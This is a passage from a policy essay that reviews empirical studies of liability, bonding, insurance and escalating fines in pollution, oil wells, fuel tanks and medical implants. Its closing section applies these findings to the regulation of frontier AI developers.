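The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using a federal database of toxic emissions covering 6,953 parent companies. After the ruling, emissions into the ground rose 5 to 9 percent at plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The increase was about 17 percent for plants with publicly traded parents. Plants without a parent company had nothing to gain from the ruling, and their emissions didn't rise.

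The plants took less care but did not cut back their activity, as output and employment hardly changed. They made at least 15 percent fewer waste-reducing changes to equipment and production processes, and as much as 35 percent fewer in some estimates.

The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts that the ruling would matter most where the subsidiary was least able to pay, and Akey and Appel found that it did. The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries that paid their suppliers late, and from plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had cleanup liabilities. It also came from companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Investors apparently understood that the case mattered to parent companies. Around the day the Supreme Court heard arguments, shares in the parents with the most plants in the affected regions gained roughly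 1 percent more than other parents' shares, though nothing similar happened on the day of the decision.

The plants report their own emissions. Nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground emissions, so the size of the estimate depends partly on how the statistical method handles zeros, but the result was similar when the researchers kept only plants that had polluted the ground before the ruling. A more basic limitation is that the researchers mostly measured waste that plants dispose of routinely, and a company may think differently about an accident that could destroy it.

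A newer study found that one more layer of subsidiaries between a parent company and a plant was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. The buffer between parent and plant was also larger when the parent's home state had stricter environmental rules. The link between layers and emissions doesn't show whether distance makes managers careless or companies put their dirtiest plants furthest away, though either would protect the parent.

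### Oil wells in Texas

A company gains less from having few assets if it must guarantee in advance that any damage it causes will be paid for. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy bonds or insurance for environmental damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. The sellers considered each producer's finances and safety record when setting prices.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares small producers, which could previously have escaped cleanup costs through bankruptcy, with large ones, which had much more to lose. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows how often each group broke water protection rules in the two years before and after the change. Small producers' violations fell noticeably, while large producers' violations showed no meaningful change.

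Better practices were only part of the reason. Many small producers cut back, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry. Most of their production moved to larger companies with better records. Some expensive production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have been greater than its benefit. In this case, requiring security both encouraged care and reduced an excessive activity.

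Because the law covered the whole state, the comparison uses large producers to estimate how small ones would have behaved without it. That is reasonable only if nothing else affected the two groups differently. Violations are also recorded only if an inspector notices them.

The law didn't solve the problem of abandoned wells. When a well stops producing, its owner is supposed to plug it so that gas and wastewater don't leak out. If the owner has gone out of business, the state has to do it. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) reports that Texas's bill for these orphan wells has reached a record $202 million because there are more of them, they are deeper, and plugging costs more.

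The bonds are also much too small. Oil & Gas Watch reports in *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* that a company bonding its wells one at a time posts $2 per foot of depth, while the state estimated the average cost of plugging at about $16 per foot in 2024. At those rates, a 10,000-foot well would carry a $20,000 bond and cost about $160,000 to plug, so an owner with no other assets would save about $140,000 by abandoning it.

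An owner that does have assets can sell the well before it has to pay for plugging. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that US wells often change owners, especially wells that earn little, and that these low-earning wells are particularly likely to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, a well produces about as much as other wells but is less likely to be plugged.

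The pattern suggests that part of a buyer's advantage is that it can't pay for the cleanup. If buyers were simply better at running old wells, we would expect them to get more oil out. But owners choose which wells to sell, so those wells may differ from the ones they keep in ways the data don't record. Each well is a small liability, but the total is large. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the number of abandoned, unplugged wells in the United States at 2.1 million.

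### Underground fuel tanks

In the late 1980s, federal rules began to require gas stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of coverage per accident. Many states helped by creating public funds that paid for cleanup and harm to neighbors in return for a fee of about $100 per tank each year. The fee was the same for a rusting steel tank as for a new double-walled one.

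The funds in Michigan and Illinois ran out of money by the mid-1990s. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the two states and in Indiana, which also kept its fund.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
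|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal standards required owners to replace or protect old tanks by 1998, but they fell most in Michigan. Yin and colleagues calculate that Michigan's switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

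Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. Zurich, for example, charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At prices like these, an owner with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks could save about $3,300 by replacing them a year sooner, which roughly covered the cost of spending the money early. An earlier leak raised the premium by 10 to 20 percent.

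About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, many of which removed old tanks, and the other half came from sites that closed. No larger share of sites closed in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leaking more.

This is the most detailed of the studies, but only one state switched. Because 14 percent of installation dates were missing in Michigan and 53 percent in Illinois, the researchers had to estimate how many tanks were in use. That affects the comparison of active sites more than the overall totals. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached about 3.5 per 100 sites. Against that baseline, the switch prevented closer to 2,000 leaks than 3,000, which is still a substantial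 gain.

Private insurance might also have led owners to hide leaks to protect their premiums. Yin and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely. Buyers normally test the soil before they purchase a station, and state inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of tanks a year in both Michigan and Illinois. Insurers paid for most of the cleanup when an owner reported a leak promptly. Federal law also set a fixed penalty of $11,000 a day for failing to report a suspected leak, which supported the risk-based premiums by discouraging owners from hiding leaks.

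A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), explains why other methods worked badly for fuel tanks. Small firms could escape a fine for a leak by declaring bankruptcy. Rules requiring better tank management, backed by fines, also failed, because regulators enforced them too weakly.

### Inspections, fines and repeat offenders

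Fines work on companies that regulators inspect and that can pay. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that inspections and enforcement significantly reduce emissions as well as violations. A fine can also influence other plants by showing that the regulator is serious, although this effect seems to fade.

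Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine raised compliance much more than an additional inspection did, and they detected no effect from non-monetary sanctions. Such comparisons are difficult because regulators choose whom to inspect. If they visit the plants they suspect, inspections will be correlated with violations even where they prevent some. The later review *Environmental enforcement and compliance* also finds important deterrent effects but adds that deterrence has limits and can't explain everything companies do about pollution.

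Under US air pollution rules, repeat offenders face higher fines, and the Environmental Protection Agency can designate them "high priority violators." *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that removing this escalation while keeping fines the same would raise pollution damage by 164 percent. Keeping damage constant without escalation would require raising fines by 519 percent, to about six times their level.

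Escalating fines can get plants to comply while collecting little money, because they fall mostly on plants that keep breaking the rule. Suppose a plant can spend $50,000 on equipment that lasts five years. Without the equipment, it breaks the limit every year. With it, the plant still breaks the limit once in those five years, by bad luck. A flat fine makes the equipment worth buying only if it exceeds $12,500, and the plant then pays that much for its one violation. Now suppose the first violation costs $1,000 and each later one $13,000. A plant without the equipment pays $53,000 in fines, while a plant with it pays $51,000 in total, of which only $1,000 is a fine.

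The two percentages come from a model of how plants decide when to invest. Blundell and colleagues fitted it to plants' behavior under escalating enforcement, then used it to predict what the same plants would do without escalation, a policy that nobody has tried. The accuracy of these predictions depends on the assumption that plants look ahead and weigh future fines against the cost of equipment.

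### Did liability stop useful inventions?

Galasso and Luo (2024) observe in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that policymakers commonly believe US product liability is onerous and discourages innovation. Few studies have tested this belief. The clearest result concerns medical implants and the companies that supply polymers for them.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sharp rise in liability risk for US polymer suppliers that had little to do with the pace of invention. They compared how innovation changed after the rise with how it changed in areas where the risk hadn't risen. Innovation in implants fell substantially. Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field, showed no significant change.

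The harm to innovation therefore appeared among implant makers, one step down the supply chain from the suppliers whose liability had increased. This makes sense if implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. A supplier that earns $50,000 a year from implant makers and fears a $10 million lawsuit will probably stop selling to them, even if the implants are worth far more than that to patients. It can still develop new polymers for its other customers.

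This was one episode in one industry, and patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions. Some of the implants that were never developed might also have injured people, in which case the fall in innovation wasn't entirely a loss. The study provides no way to separate those implants from the ones that would have helped.

### What carries over to AI

The findings on avoiding liability are the most likely to apply to AI, because they depend on which company holds the money and not on the kind of accident. A developer can put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets as easily as a chemical company can, and it can sell an old model as an oil producer sells an old well. Ringleb and Wiggins's point about delay may also apply, because a model's weights can stay in circulation for years after the company that trained them has spent its money or closed.

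The size of the reaction is harder to apply to AI developers. In the earlier worked example, moving a project into a thinly funded subsidiary made a catastrophe ten times as likely. After *Bestfoods*, emissions rose by less than 10%. The example assumes liability is the only reason to be careful, but chemical plants had several others. Federal law still controlled waste at working plants, and each subsidiary still owed money for its own cleanups. Frontier developers face fewer detailed rules, so liability may matter more to them, but the modest effect of *Bestfoods* is a reason not to treat the tenfold figure as a forecast.

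Compulsory bonds and insurance worked in Texas and Michigan because the companies selling them could tell good risks from bad ones. An insurer could ask how old a tank was and whether it had one wall or two, and it could learn from thousands of past leaks how each affected the risk. Nobody has a similar record for frontier AI. Nuclear insurers had far fewer accidents to learn from, but they could rely on engineers who understood how reactors fail.

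The Texas bonds also show the risk of setting required amounts too low. They cover about an eighth of the average cost of plugging a well, and owners still abandon wells. Similarly, a requirement to carry $2 billion of insurance would cover only 1 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe.

Much of the improvement in both states came from closing the worst operations. Michigan alone had more than 25,000 tank sites, so the leakiest ones could close and drivers could still buy plenty of gasoline. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. If an insurance requirement drove one out, its customers and engineers would go to the others, and the public would be safer only if the remaining developers were more careful. The larger companies had better records in Texas, but the largest AI companies train the most capable models, so moving business toward them could concentrate the danger even if they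 are careful.

The air pollution results support escalating fines, like those in New York's RAISE Act, for duties that AI developers perform repeatedly. But the results come from plants that regulators could catch more than once and that could fix the problem by buying known equipment, so they don't show how to deter a first violation that might cause a catastrophe.

The implant study supports Ramakrishnan's concern about lost benefits more than it supports the claim that liability would stop AI research. A developer that sells a general model to thousands of businesses resembles the polymer supplier. The developer may earn very little from a small company that makes a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and strict liability could lead it to ban medical uses while continuing to improve the model. However, the supplier could avoid liability by dropping one group of customers, which wouldn't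 protect a developer whose main product could cause a catastrophe. Liability for catastrophes might therefore slow that developer's central research too.

These studies all measured kinds of events that had happened before. Michigan had roughly 1,600 leaks a year in the early 1990s, enough for researchers to detect a change within a few years. In the worked example, each release has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe under the basic safety regime and a 0.5 percent chance under the advanced one. To tell the two regimes apart with ordinary statistical confidence, researchers would need about 2,400 releases under each, with around 24 catastrophes under the basic regime and 12 under the advanced one.

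If developers reported smaller AI incidents, researchers could study those instead, as they studied leaks. But while a double-walled tank stops both slow leaks and disastrous ones, a filter that prevents near misses may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers studying small incidents would still count that filter as a success.
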